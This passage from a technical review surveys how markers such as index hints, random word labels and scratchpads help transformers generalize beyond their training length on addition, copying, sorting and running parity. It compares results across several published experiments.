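Models can also get from short sums to 100 digits without hints. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained a 150-million-parameter transformer on numbers of up to 50 digits and reached 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums with a scratchpad.

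Their scratchpad copies the whole problem at every step with a small change. For 4324 + 139, the first step is 432e+13j(1,3). The letters e and j stand for the digits 4 and 9 and show which two digits the model is adding. Their sum is 13, so the brackets contain a carry of 1 and a result of 3. The next step is 43c+1d(0,63), where the model has dropped the finished digits, moved the letters one place to the left and added 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

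Like index hints, the letters distinguish the current pair of digits from all the others. But only one pair has letters at a time, and the model moves them along as it works. The positional encoding, Hard-ALiBi, suits this constant copying because some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens, while others attend to the whole context without any information about distance.

The disadvantage is that the output is long, because each step repeats the remaining digits of both numbers and the result so far. A 100-digit sum takes roughly 15,000 tokens, compared with about 200 for a hinted answer. Hou and colleagues describe the accuracy that Zhou, Alon and colleagues achieved as somewhat better than their own. Hou and colleagues also trained five models with different seeds and found significant variation, but considered their results more robust than earlier ones.

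Another alternative is to give matching digits the same position number instead of writing a marker in the text. McLeish and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2024, and *Position as Probability* lists its accuracy as 97.9% at 100 digits after training on only 20.

A more recent test of index hints themselves had much weaker results. For *The Imitation Game* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model with seven billion parameters, on sums of 10 to 30 digits. They trained separate models with hints, with reversed numbers and with the paper's own method, a scratchpad that copies out the digits it needs before each step. These are the percentages of correct answers:

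| Format | 10–30 digits (training range) | 31–40 digits | 41–50 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints | 57.0 | 34.5 | 24.0 |
| Reversed numbers | 39.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| The paper's scratchpad | 97.0 | 92.5 | 86.5 |

The hinted model did better than the reversed model within the training range but worse on the longest sums. The hinted model still got more than 40% of sums wrong at lengths it had trained on, so learning addition itself was much of the difficulty.

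This experiment differs from the earlier studies in several ways that could matter. The two numbers had different lengths and could contain decimal points, and the hints counted outward from the decimal point. The hinted numbers were in ordinary order, whereas both earlier groups combined hints with reversal in their most successful experiments. The experiment used about 100,000 training examples, compared with 30 million in the 2024 study.

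The results therefore don't contradict the earlier ones, but they suggest that adding hints to an existing language model is not enough to reproduce them. The comparison also has no baseline model fine-tuned on plain numbers, so we can't measure how much the hints helped.

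## Do copying and sorting need markers too?

To copy a sequence, a model only has to find the next item and write it down. Copying therefore tests lookup more directly than addition, where a wrong carry can also make the answer wrong.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained transformers on two versions of the copying task that differed only in their alphabet. In one, each string was drawn from 100 tokens with no repeats, and models trained on strings of up to 40 tokens copied 50-token strings perfectly. In the other, the strings contained only two symbols, and the models failed on strings longer than those in training. Model size and the number of training steps were the same in both versions.

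### Distinct tokens as their own markers

To copy distinct tokens, a model needs only an induction head. The RASP-L program for this task has one line, which finds the first occurrence of the current token and writes the token after it. The prompt has a start symbol before the string and an end symbol after it, and a second start symbol begins the copy. Here is what the program does with a string of distinct letters and with a string of bits:

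| Step | Copying k m p t | Copying 0 1 0 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start leads to k | start leads to 0 |
| 2 | k leads to m | 0 leads to 1 |
| 3 | m leads to p | 1 leads to 0 |
| 4 | p leads to t | 0 leads to 1, but the correct token is 0 |
| 5 | t leads to the end symbol | 1 leads to 0, but the string should have ended |

With the bits, the program keeps returning to the first 0 and writes 0 1 0 1 forever. A trained attention head might instead spread its weight over all three 0s in the original, but that wouldn't help because a different token follows each one.

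A person would copy both strings the same way, keeping a finger on the current item and moving it one place to the right each time. The strings differ only in how easily a model can find its place again. Each letter in k m p t occurs once in the original, so it identifies its place as a marker would. Like index hints, distinct tokens limit the length of the string, since a string with no repeats from an alphabet of 100 tokens can be at most 100 tokens long.

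If a model can't recognize its place by content, it has to calculate with positions, which RASP-L doesn't allow. As in addition, the distance back to the token to be copied depends on the length of the string. With one separator before the copy, that distance is 41 tokens for the longest training strings and 51 for the test strings.

### Matching runs of tokens

Repeated tokens don't always make copying fail, because a model can match more than one token at a time. For example, a program that matches pairs copies 0 1 0 0 correctly. After it has written 0 1 0, the last two tokens are 1 0. This pair occurs only once in the original, where 0 follows it, so the program writes 0. The last two tokens are now 0 0, and the end symbol follows that pair in the original.

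Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, extended this idea to runs of n tokens, also known as n-grams. They constructed a two-layer transformer that works as follows:

1. It combines the last n tokens into a single code for the whole run.
2. It finds the earlier place with the same code and writes the token that came next.

This work introduced the Hard-ALiBi encoding, which Hou and colleagues later used for addition. The encoding's short-range heads build the code, and an unrestricted head finds the match.

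The construction copies a string perfectly if no run of n tokens occurs in it twice. For random strings of L tokens from an alphabet of D symbols, Jelassi and colleagues prove that

chance of a repeated run < L² / Dⁿ

The run length needed to keep this bound below 1% depends heavily on the alphabet:

| Random string | Run length needed | Bound on the chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 50 letters from an alphabet of 26 | 4 | 0.55% |
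| 1,000 letters from an alphabet of 26 | 6 | 0.32% |
| 50 bits | 18 | 0.95% |

With 26 letters, a model that matches six tokens instead of four can copy strings 20 times as long. Short runs are almost useless when there are only two symbols, because they soon repeat. A 50-bit string contains 46 runs of five bits, but only 32 different runs are possible, so at least one must occur twice.

To see whether transformers learn to copy in this way, the group trained models with about 160 million parameters on random strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Any string of more than 26 letters contains repeats, so matching single letters was not enough. Even so, the share of strings copied without error fell only gradually as length increased. Models with Hard-ALiBi generalized to the longest strings, well beyond the length of the model's full input during training.

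The researchers also trained networks that compress all their input into a memory of fixed size. The accuracy of these networks dropped to zero on strings only slightly longer than 50 letters. Such a network has to store the whole string in its memory, whereas a transformer can look back at the original.

In a further test, the transformers failed on strings whose duplicated runs were too long, as expected if they find their place by matching runs. This is better evidence about the mechanism than high accuracy alone, because a model that used position instead would have no trouble with duplicates.

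Models can handle ordinary repetition of letters, but they have trouble when the text around the current place looks the same as text elsewhere in the string. In principle, a transformer could copy most random 50-bit strings by matching runs of 18 bits, but the models of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues evidently didn't learn a method like this that worked beyond their training length. No fixed run length works for every string. For example, in a string of forty-nine 0s followed by a 1, a model that matches 18 bits can't tell when to write the 1.

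Markers would remove this difficulty entirely, because each one occurs only once in the original.

### Markers on repeated digits

With index hints, the string 0 1 0 0 would become a0b1c0d0, and the model would write that same text as its answer. Hinted addition already includes every step this takes, and also requires computing the sum and the carry, so hints ought to help with copying too. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used hints for addition and parity but didn't test them on copying or sorting.

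In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test on repeated symbols. They fine-tuned T5-base, a pretrained language model with 220 million parameters, to copy random numbers of up to five digits.

Without markers, the model handled random numbers of up to seven digits almost perfectly. Its few errors came from repeated patterns. In one case, it copied 6 0 6 0 6 5 as 6 0 6 5. A model that copies by matching runs of tokens would make this mistake. After it writes 6 0 6, the last pair is 0 6, which occurs twice in the original. The first 0 6 is followed by 0 and the second by 5, so a model that picks the second match skips two digits.

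The group then tested numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 2 2 2 2 2. T5 copied only 78% of the five-digit ones correctly, although it had trained on numbers of that length. Only one in every 10,000 random five-digit strings is a single repeated digit, so the training data contained hardly any examples.

Qian and colleagues tried two kinds of marker, written in both the input and the answer:

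- **Ordered markers** follow the alphabet, so 2 2 2 becomes A 2 B 2 C 2.
- **Random markers** come in no particular order, as in E 2 X 2 J 2.

Both kinds of marker raised accuracy on five-digit repeated numbers from 78% to 100%. The training numbers were as random as before, so the markers evidently made up for the lack of repeats in the training data.

DeBERTa, a pretrained model that represents each token's content and position separately, also reached 100% on these numbers without markers. But it failed on longer ones, where T5 with markers did significantly better.

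However, the markers didn't solve the problem of length. With no markers and only four examples in its prompt, GPT-3 copied long repeated numbers better than T5 did with markers, but it still did poorly beyond about 30 digits. The repetition caused this limit, since GPT-3 copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly.

One likely reason T5 gained so little at greater lengths is that its training numbers were short. Five digits use only five markers, so if the ordered markers always start at A, F never appears in training. Even without that problem, five digits may be too few to rule out shortcuts. In hinted addition, models trained on up to 10 digits didn't generalize at all.

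Markers also failed to help much with reversing a list. Qian and colleagues trained T5 on lists of up to five words and tested it on up to 30. In this experiment, only the input had markers:

A bike, B cat, C pen → pen, cat, bike

The model therefore had no markers in its answer to match against the input. To find the word that comes after "pen", it would have to look up the marker C, work out that B comes before it, and then find B. Missing markers in the answer can't be the whole explanation, though, because generalization didn't significantly improve either when the model first wrote out "C is pen. B is cat. A is bike." and then the reversed list. The models tended to write only part of longer lists. Qian and colleagues suggest a different reason, that the distance between a word and its copy keeps growing as the model writes.

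One method did work at every length tested. The group gave the model a cursor and trained it to write actions instead of digits: move the cursor one place right, check whether the string has ended, and copy the digit under the cursor. With 15 examples of up to five digits, T5 and GPT-3 copied repeated numbers of up to 80 digits with 100% accuracy.

Here the cursor marks the current position, so the model doesn't have to find it. This fits the idea that lookup was the obstacle, but it isn't conclusive because the new task is also much easier in other ways. The model repeats the same few actions until the check detects the end of the string, and it never has to reproduce the digits itself.

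### Sorting without positions

Sorting numbers that are all different is easy for a transformer, even though it seems harder than copying because the model has to rearrange the items. The RASP-L program of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues again has only one line, which writes the smallest item greater than the current one.

Suppose the list is 4 12 3 7 and the separator after it counts as smaller than any number. The smallest number greater than the separator is 3, so the program writes 3. The smallest number greater than 3 is 4, so it writes 4 next, then 7 and 12. No number in the list is greater than 12, so the sorted list is finished.

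The program never uses an item's position. It would give the same answer for 7 3 12 4, and the rule is the same for a list of any length. The numbers already written don't interfere, because none of them is greater than the current one. Each number's value determines its place in the answer, so the values serve the same purpose as markers.

Attention can perform this search in a single step. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues show how to build a score that selects the largest or smallest item that passes a test. For sorting numbers from 1 to 100, the score of each earlier item could be

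score = 200 × (1 if the item is greater than the current one, otherwise 0) − the item's value

If the current number is 4, the scores in the example are 193 for 7, 188 for 12, −3 for 3 and −4 for 4. In this idealized version, the head puts all its weight on 7, which has the highest score. A trained head also puts some weight on other numbers, and a longer list contains more numbers close to the right value.

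The researchers trained two-layer transformers on lists of different tokens from an ordered alphabet of 100. When the longest training lists had 35 or more items, the models generalized strongly to 50 items, based on the median of 20 runs for each training length. Models trained only on shorter lists generalized less well.

Sorting and copying distinct tokens thus both behave as the RASP-L conjecture predicts. However, these tasks are among the few handmade examples that originally supported the conjecture, and *Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025) found no support for it on hundreds of generated tasks.

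### Random ordered labels

Li and McClelland (2022) used a kind of marker for both copying and sorting before the term "index hints" existed. In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, they replaced the usual positional encoding with a random whole-number label for each item. The labels went up to 50 and always increased from left to right, so three items might be labeled 7, 19 and 32. The model had to output each item together with its label.

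Under this scheme, copying becomes sorting by label. After the item labelled 7, the model has to find the item with the smallest label greater than 7. It can't just add 1 to the current label, because the labels have random gaps. To reverse the sequence, the model instead finds the item with the largest label smaller than the current one.

The items were objects with one of five shapes, five colours and five textures, which gives 125 combinations. Besides copying and reversing, the tasks included:

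- **Grouping**, which arranges the items by shape or by colour but keeps the original order within each group.
- **Sorting**, which arranges them by all three features, starting with either shape or colour.

Grouping combines the other tasks. The model compares two items by shape, and by label if their shapes are the same.

Li and McClelland trained small transformers on sequences of 5 to 25 items and tested them on 26 to 50. Because the labels were spread over the whole range up to 50, the models had already seen the labels that longer sequences would need. The following percentages are averages over four runs on the longer sequences:

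| Task | Layers | Order information | Items correct | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | Random labels | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse | 1 | Random labels | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Group by shape | 2 | Random labels | 98.4 | 99.3 |
| Sort, shape first | 1 | Random labels | 76.5 | 51.8 |
| Sort, shape first | 2 | Random labels | 99.6 | 98.4 |
| Sort, shape first | 2 | Learned positions | 73.2 | 40.5 |
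| Sort, shape first | 2 | Sinusoidal positions | 57.0 | 16.5 |

All these models had one attention head per layer. Sinusoidal positions are a fixed encoding made of waves of different frequencies.

One layer was enough for copying, whereas an induction head needs two. This is probably because Li and McClelland added the label's vector to the item's vector, so each token contained both from the start. An attention head could then find the right label and read the item in one step.

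Sorting needed two layers. One-layer models correctly produced the beginning and end of the sorted list, where the same few objects usually appear, but failed in the middle. In two-layer models, the head in the first layer attended mostly to items with the same shape as the current one, and the head in the second layer attended almost exclusively to the next item in the answer.

The scores are higher than they would be under exact match because they are calculated per item, with partial credit for an item that has only some of its features right. During this test, the models also received the correct earlier answers instead of their own. The share of perfect sequences fell with length, though the models usually got at least 95% of a long sequence right. Li and McClelland also chose the point in each run where accuracy on longer sequences was highest, which favours the models, as reporting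 the best of several runs would.

These figures don't show how much the labels helped with copying, because only sorting was compared with ordinary positions. Models with labels did much better at sorting, but part of that gap reflects poor learning of the task itself, since the models with ordinary positions did worse even on the training lengths. Those models also had to output the position of each item, which Li and McClelland suggest may have put the sinusoidal encoding at a further disadvantage.

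With the same approach, a two-layer model with one head in the first layer and four in the second learned all six tasks at once. It got 99.4% of items and 99.2% of labels right on the longer sequences. But when the six-task models had to continue from their own earlier output, they became worse at predicting where the answer should end.

A later version of this work, *Representations and Computations in Transformers That Support Generalization on Structured Tasks* (Li and McClelland, 2023), reports that drawing labels from a larger set also made learning faster. The vectors the model learned for the labels reflected the labels' order when the task required it.

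Random ordered labels resemble index hints in that the same symbol accompanies an item in the input and the answer. But the labels have gaps between them, and each shares a token with its item instead of standing next to it. Neither Li and McClelland nor Qian and colleagues tested index hints in the format used for addition, a random run of consecutive symbols written as separate tokens. A direct test would be to train models to copy strings over a two-symbol alphabet with and without such hints, using the same training and test lengths in both cases, but none of the copying and sorting experiments described here did this.

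### Repeated numbers and the successor task

The one-line sorting program drops repeated numbers. Given 3 5 3, it writes 3 and then 5, because the second 3 is not greater than the first. To sort lists with repeats, a model also has to work out how many copies of the current number are left to write.

A RASP-L program can't compare the results of two separate counts, so it can't count the 3s in the list and in the answer and check whether the totals match. Repeats therefore cause trouble in sorting because the model can't determine how many copies it has written, whereas in copying they cause trouble because it can't determine its place in the original.

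Markers could help here too. If the two 3s had different markers, the model could sort first by value and then by marker, and the one-line rule would work again. Li and McClelland's labels allow this in principle, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of repeated items.

In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) improved sorting without adding any symbols. They used task hinting, which means training the model on an easier, related task alongside the main one. Despite the similar name, task hinting is unrelated to index hints.

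The lists to be sorted contained numbers from 1 to 100, drawn at random with repeats allowed. Training lists had up to 20 numbers, but 80% of them had only two to five, to imitate real data, in which short examples are more common. The models always learned to sort lists of these lengths perfectly.

With ordinary training, increasing the training set from 1 million to 160 million lists raised accuracy on 50-number lists from 64% to nearly 90%, but accuracy on 100-number lists stayed below 1%. Making the model deeper didn't help at that length either.

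The extra task that helped most was to find a number's successor. Given the list 5 3 1 4 2 and the number 4, for example, the model has to answer 5. Awasthi and Gupta split the training data equally between the two tasks and alternated between them. The model used the same layers for both, with a separate output layer for each task. They also tried a training set in which 10% of the lists had extra repeats. With 160 million training examples and a two-layer model, accuracy on 100-number lists was as follows:

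| Training tasks | Ordinary lists | With extra repeats in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | Below 1% | Close to 0% |
| Sorting and successor | 52.4% | 92.6% |

The extra repeats raised accuracy by 40 percentage points with the successor task, but made no difference without it. Lack of practice with repeated numbers was therefore one obstacle, but more practice helped only once something else had improved.

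The successor task applies the one-line sorting rule once. It may help by removing a possible shortcut. While sorting, a model can use the number of items it has already written as a clue to the next value, since the middle of a sorted list usually contains numbers near 50. The successor task has no partly written answer, so the model has to compare the numbers themselves. Awasthi and Gupta themselves propose that a network tends toward a particular way of solving a task, and that extra tasks help when they match it.

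Other extra tasks were less useful. In one, the model saw a list containing a single repeated number and the beginning of a copy, and had to complete the copy, which helped only slightly. In another, it had to say which of two numbers occurred less often in a list. This made the model worse at sorting longer lists than having no extra task, even though it seems like good preparation for handling repeats.

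The researchers also improved accuracy on longer lists by adding a small number of parameters that depend on list length. This worked even without the successor task, which suggests that some of the models had a usable sorting method that became less precise as lists grew.

### Different results for plain sorting

Depending on the paper, transformers without markers sort long lists well, badly or hardly at all. But the experiments differ in several ways at once:

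| Experiment | Items | Training lengths | Test lengths | Result without markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Bradley and colleagues | Different tokens | 1 to 35 or more, equally common | 50 | Strong generalization |
| Awasthi and Gupta, sorting only | Numbers with repeats | Up to 20, mostly 2 to 5 | 50 | 64% to nearly 90% of lists |
| Awasthi and Gupta, sorting only | Numbers with repeats | Up to 20, mostly 2 to 5 | 100 | Below 1% of lists |
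| Li and McClelland, ordinary positions | Objects with three features | 5 to 25 | 26 to 50 | 57% to 73% of items |

The most obvious difference is how far the tests go beyond the training length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found strong generalization at about 1.4 times the training length, whereas Awasthi and Gupta's 100-number lists were five times as long as any in training. Their models still sorted most lists correctly at 50 numbers, 2.5 times the training length. The two studies therefore contradict each other much less than the figure of below 1% suggests.

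Repeats also matter more in longer lists. About 10% of random lists of five numbers from 1 to 100 contain a repeat, compared with about 87% of lists of 20. A list of 100 has about 63 different values on average, so more than a third of its items are extra copies. Most of Awasthi and Gupta's training lists had five numbers or fewer, so their models had little practice with the repeats that make the longest lists difficult. Lists without repeated tokens avoid this problem.

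Li and McClelland's task was also harder because their models received three separate features and had to know which to compare first, whereas a model that sorts single numbers can learn one order for all of them. Their percentages are of items rather than whole lists, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

McLeish and colleagues tested another version of the sorting task in 2024. Each list contains multi-digit numbers labeled with index letters, and the model writes the letters in the sorted order of the numbers, not the numbers themselves. To find the next letter, it has to search the list and compare numbers digit by digit, so the task combines sorting with the alignment problem of addition. Although the letters look like index hints, they name whole numbers and make up the answer, so the task requires them. The experiment compared positional encodings and network designs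 rather than lists with and without letters.

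## Which properties must the markers have?

Markers have to match between the input and the answer, and each one has to identify a single place in the problem. The model also has to be trained on markers varied enough that it can use those in longer problems. Much of the evidence comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues, who found markers that worked, then changed them in four ways that made them fail.

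### Running parity

The main task in this study was running parity, in which the model writes one parity symbol for each bit. Each symbol takes three steps:

1. Find the current bit.
2. Read the previous parity, which is the last symbol the model wrote.
3. Flip the parity if the bit is 1, or keep it if the bit is 0.

Step 3 has only four possible cases and step 2 never requires a search, so the researchers suspected step 1. When a string of n bits is followed by one separator, the current bit is n + 1 tokens before the parity symbol that depends on it. This distance was 11 to 21 tokens in the training problems and 61 in the longest test problems.

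Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained language models, with about 350 to 560 million parameters, on strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 60. The models encode position differently. OPT-350M uses learned position vectors, Pythia-410M uses rotary encoding, and BLOOMZ-560M uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. Training on parity took 32,000 steps with 64 problems each, or about two million problems including any repeats.

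### Plain, interleaved and marked scratchpads

BLOOMZ did barely better on long strings with the plain scratchpad, which puts all the parities after all the bits, than with no scratchpad. Writing down intermediate results was evidently not enough when the model still had to find each bit.

The researchers then removed the search by putting each parity directly after its bit. In this interleaved format, the bits 1 0 1 and their parities 1 1 0 become 1 1 0 1 1 0. They supplied the bits one at a time, and the model filled in the parities. When the model predicts a parity, the current bit is always the last token and the previous parity is the token before it. With this format, BLOOMZ generalized perfectly to 60 bits.

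The model can therefore learn the parity rule and apply it 60 times in a row. We learn less from this result about why the plain format fails, because interleaving removes all long-distance lookup at once. A model that needs only the last two tokens can ignore the rest of a long input, including anything that might cause errors.

Markers are a better test because the bits stay far from their matching parities. For each problem, Ebrahimi and colleagues drew a different random word for every bit and put it before both the bit and the matching parity. They drew the words from all the tokens in the vocabulary that begin with a space and contain only English letters. A 60-bit problem with markers has about 240 tokens, compared with about 80 for the longest training problems. BLOOMZ still generalized perfectly to 60 bits, and the other two models gave similar results.

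In one version, BLOOMZ wrote the markers in its answer. In another, the researchers inserted the correct marker before each parity. Accuracy was nearly the same in both, so BLOOMZ had little trouble producing the markers.

### Four kinds of marker that failed

The table shows each kind of marker on the bits 1 0 1. The words are placeholders for random draws.

| Markers | Input | Answer | Same in input and answer | One place per marker | All markers in training |
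|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, aligned | river 1 lamp 0 stone 1 | river 1 lamp 1 stone 0 | Yes | Yes | Drawn from the same pool |
| Constant | # 1 # 0 # 1 | # 1 # 1 # 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Non-aligned | river 1 lamp 0 stone 1 | cloud 1 fork 1 bell 0 | No | Yes | Drawn from the same pool |
| Cyclic | red 1 green 0 yellow 1 | red 1 green 1 yellow 0 | Yes | Only up to 10 bits | Yes |
| Consecutive numbers | 1 b 2 a 3 b | 1 b 2 b 3 a | Yes | Yes | Only 1 to 20 |

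Only the random, aligned markers let BLOOMZ generalize to longer strings.

**Constant markers** test whether extra tokens help for reasons unrelated to lookup. A longer text gives the model more computation and more places to store intermediate results. Markers might also serve as attention sinks, the few uninformative tokens on which transformers tend to put a lot of attention. A repeated # offers the same advantages as a random word but didn't help, so these advantages alone can't explain why random markers work.

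**Non-aligned markers** test whether making every bit distinguishable is enough. The researchers drew 2n words for n bits, half for the input and half for the answer. Each bit had a unique word next to it, but none of the words in the answer appeared in the input. To write the parity after "fork", the model still had to work out that "fork" was the second word in the answer and find the second word in the input.

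**Cyclic markers** test whether matching still works when a marker has several possible matches. The researchers repeated ten colour names in a fixed order. Each colour occurs once in a 10-bit string, twice in a 20-bit string and six times in a 60-bit string. On the longest strings, the model would have to find, for example, the fourth "red", which again means looking it up by position. Matching several markers in a row doesn't narrow the choice, because the colours always come in the same order.

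**Consecutive numbers** are aligned and unique, so a model that had learned to match any two equal symbols could find every bit. For this variant, the researchers wrote the bits as a and b to distinguish them from the markers. The training strings contained only the markers 1 to 20, so markers from 21 upward were new in the test. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare these markers to an absolute positional encoding.

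The numbers also differ from random words in that each one always marks the same place. Because 7 always marks the seventh bit, for example, the model could learn twenty separate associations instead of a general matching rule. The two explanations are hard to separate because, if each place always has the same marker, any place beyond the training length has an unfamiliar one.

In another experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with random English words as markers and then tested it with whole numbers instead. Accuracy fell, but the plotted scores stayed between 70% and 100%, so what the model had learned worked fairly well, though not perfectly, on symbols that had never served as markers. The use of unfamiliar symbols therefore seems unlikely to explain the complete failure of consecutive numbers by itself. A large random pool of markers probably also pushes the model toward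 general matching, since learning a separate association for every word at every place would be impractical.

### How many markers the model needs

Not every bit needs its own marker. Ebrahimi and colleagues also put markers only before every second bit, every third bit and so on. With every second bit marked, the input and answer for 1 0 1 0 look like this:

river 1 0 lamp 1 0 → river 1 1 lamp 0 0

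To write the second parity after "river" in the answer, the model has to find "river" in the input and take the second bit after it. Performance hardly changed with intervals of up to three bits between markers, but the benefit began to fade when the intervals exceeded five. The model could evidently look up a bit by its position over a few tokens, as long as a marker led it to the right part of the input.

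The decline at wider intervals is harder to explain. Unfamiliar distances can't be the whole cause, because with an interval of six the model has to find at most the sixth bit after a marker, and every training string is long enough to give it practice at this. The model may learn to rely on markers less when there are only a few, because it can fit strings of 10 to 20 bits without any.

### Which tokens influence the answer

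Accuracy doesn't show whether the model never found the right bit or found it and then made a mistake. To check, Ebrahimi and colleagues used input attribution, which estimates how much each earlier token influences an output. They multiplied each token's vector by a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the vector changed slightly. For running parity, a plot of these estimates should show two diagonal lines, one for the current bit and one for the previous parity.

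The researchers applied this method to a 40-bit string, with models trained on 10 to 20 bits. Without markers, the influence of the current bit followed the expected line for the first 20 outputs and then became scrambled, whereas with markers the pattern stayed nearly perfect beyond the training length. This supports the idea that the model without markers fails to find the bit, although gradients show only approximately what a network uses.

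The point at which the pattern breaks down suggests how the unmarked model used position. In a 40-bit string, every current bit is 41 tokens back, about twice the greatest distance in training, so a model that relied only on this distance would have failed from the first output. The unmarked model seems instead to have learned which bit goes with which output by its number in the string, up to the twentieth.

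### Random words in addition

Ebrahimi and colleagues also fine-tuned BLOOMZ on sums of 5 to 10 digits and tested it on up to 14. The model wrote each answer twice, first in reversed order and then in ordinary order. The researchers compared three ways of marking the digits:

- Digits with the same place value had the same random word.
- They had the same word, and zeros made the two numbers equally long.
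- The two numbers had different words, and the answer repeated both words before the digit they produced.

In the third format, 12 + 39 might become "river 1 lamp 2 + stone 3 cloud 9". The model has to write both "cloud" and "lamp" before the ones digit of the answer. Both words are easy to find in the input, but nothing about them shows that they mark the same place value. The model has to match them by position, which is the task that markers were supposed to remove.

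Aligned markers guided the model to the correct digits, and the added zeros made the format simpler. The addition test was less demanding than the parity test, because the longest sums were only 1.4 times the training length, while the longest bit strings were three times the training length. The test set also had only 32 sums of each length, so a single error changes the score for that length by about three percentage points.

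### Powers of ten

Fixed markers can be very useful within the training range. Nogueira and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on only 1,000 sums with powers of ten as markers. The 220-million-parameter version was nearly 100% accurate on numbers of up to 15 digits. When spaces separated the digits instead, accuracy had fallen to zero by 15 digits.

More data largely removed this difference. With 10 million training sums of up to 30 digits, nearly every way of writing the numbers gave an accuracy above 99.9%. The markers made addition much quicker to learn but were not essential within a fixed range of lengths.

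With enough training, all four sizes of T5 that the group tested could add numbers of up to 60 digits almost perfectly, provided the training data went up to 60 digits too. When training stopped at 50 digits, accuracy on 60-digit sums depended heavily on the model and on the order of the digits:

| Parameters | Answer in ordinary order | Answer in reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4% | 0.0% |
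| 220 million | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| 770 million | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 98.8% | 97.4% |

The largest model did well only when it was trained on long numbers. The three larger models all scored zero on 20-digit sums after training on numbers of up to 15 digits. After training on up to 30 digits, the 770-million-parameter model scored between 20% and 50% on 60-digit sums, whether it had 100,000 training examples or 10 million. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a rule for addition that works regardless of length.

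Reversing the answer made generalization worse here, but it usually helped in later work on index hints. The researchers suspected that the models tended to stop at the greatest length in their training data. In ordinary order, the answer begins with its highest power of ten, so the model has to set the length at the start.

But models that wrote in ordinary order made a different mistake. In one example, a model trained on up to 30 digits correctly wrote the markers from 10e60 down to 10e38. It then jumped to 10e27, skipping ten places, and continued correctly to 10e0. It stopped at the right marker, so premature stopping was not the cause. Similar jumps occurred with other model sizes, amounts of data and training lengths.

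The researchers could not explain these jumps, but unfamiliar symbols may have played a part. Training on up to 30 digits includes the marker 10e27 but never 10e38, so the model had jumped from a stretch of unfamiliar markers back to familiar ones.

### Drawing a random run of hints

Index hints are also consecutive symbols, but both Zhou, Bradley and colleagues and Zhou, Alon and colleagues started the hints for each training problem at a random point in a longer set of symbols, so training covered the whole set. Zhou, Alon and colleagues chose the hints for test problems the same way.

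The same method could be applied to the consecutive numbers that failed in the parity experiment. A 20-bit training string could start with any marker from 1 to 41 instead of always starting with 1. The training data would then contain every number up to 60 and every step between neighbours, such as 47 to 48. The model would have seen every marker and step in a 60-bit test string, though never all 60 markers together. Because no marker would have a fixed place, the model couldn't learn that 7 always means the seventh bit.

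When runs are chosen at random, some symbols appear in training more often than others. In 40-digit addition, each problem uses a run of 41 hints from a set of 102. If every starting point is equally likely, a symbol in the middle of the set appears in about 66% of problems, but the first and last symbols each appear in only 1.6%. A very long sum uses these rare symbols as well as the common ones.

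One way to even this out is to treat the ordered set as a circle, so that the first symbol follows the last. Each symbol then appears in about 40% of the longest training problems. McLeish and colleagues implemented both the circular and the ordinary version in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024). They trained on sums of up to 20 digits and reported results similar to those of the earlier work on index hints. They didn't train on longer numbers because evaluation with the extra tokens took a lot of compute.

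Randomized positions, which Zhou, Alon and colleagues used alongside hints, apply the same principle inside the network. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) proposed a method of this kind after finding that models failed on longer sequences because training had never covered the positions in them. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) replaces whole-number positions with random decimals between 0 and 1, sorted from smallest to largest. In testing, the positions are evenly spaced over the same range. Positions in a longer sequence are therefore closer together but still within the range, and the random gaps in training prepare the model for different spacings.

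### Why did markers fail without pretraining?

Random words worked as markers only in pretrained models. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained BLOOMZ from random starting weights, for twice as many epochs as in fine-tuning, the markers did not help on parity. The researchers suggest that the model needs two kinds of lookup, one to find the matching marker far away and another to read the token next to it. Pretraining on ordinary language might allow the second kind to keep working on longer inputs.

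But Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had already trained small transformers from scratch on parity with index hints. Some models trained on up to 30 bits solved 50-bit problems perfectly, as did all the models trained on up to 40 bits. Markers can therefore work without pretraining, so the explanation must involve some other difference between the two experiments.

The hinted parity format differs from the running parity described above. For the bits 0 0 1 1 0, the complete text is:

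a0b0c1d1e0>+c-d+

A plus sign means the number of 1s so far is even, and a minus sign means it is odd. The answer begins with a plus because there have been no 1s yet. The model then writes the hint for each 1, followed by the new parity, and skips the 0s.

This makes the parity even easier to update, because each 1 flips it and the signs alternate. Finding the next 1 is harder. Since the hints are in order, the model can look for the nearest hint after the current hint that has a 1 beside it, much as the one-line sorting program looks for the smallest number greater than the current number. Random words have no such order. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' format, the model instead visits every bit and has to combine its value with the previous parity.

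The two experiments also used very different models and training:

| | Ebrahimi and colleagues, from scratch | Zhou, Bradley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | Random words from a large pool | Random run of ordered symbols |
| Parities in the answer | One for every bit | One at the start and one for every 1 |
| Training lengths | 10 to 20 bits | 1 bit up to a maximum that varied, such as 40 |
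| Test length | Up to 60 bits | 50 bits |
| Model | 560 million parameters | 6 layers, about 20 million parameters |
| Positional encoding | ALiBi | Learned vectors, with problems packed together and shifted |
| Tokens that count toward the training loss | Only those the model has to predict in the answer | All tokens, including the prompt |
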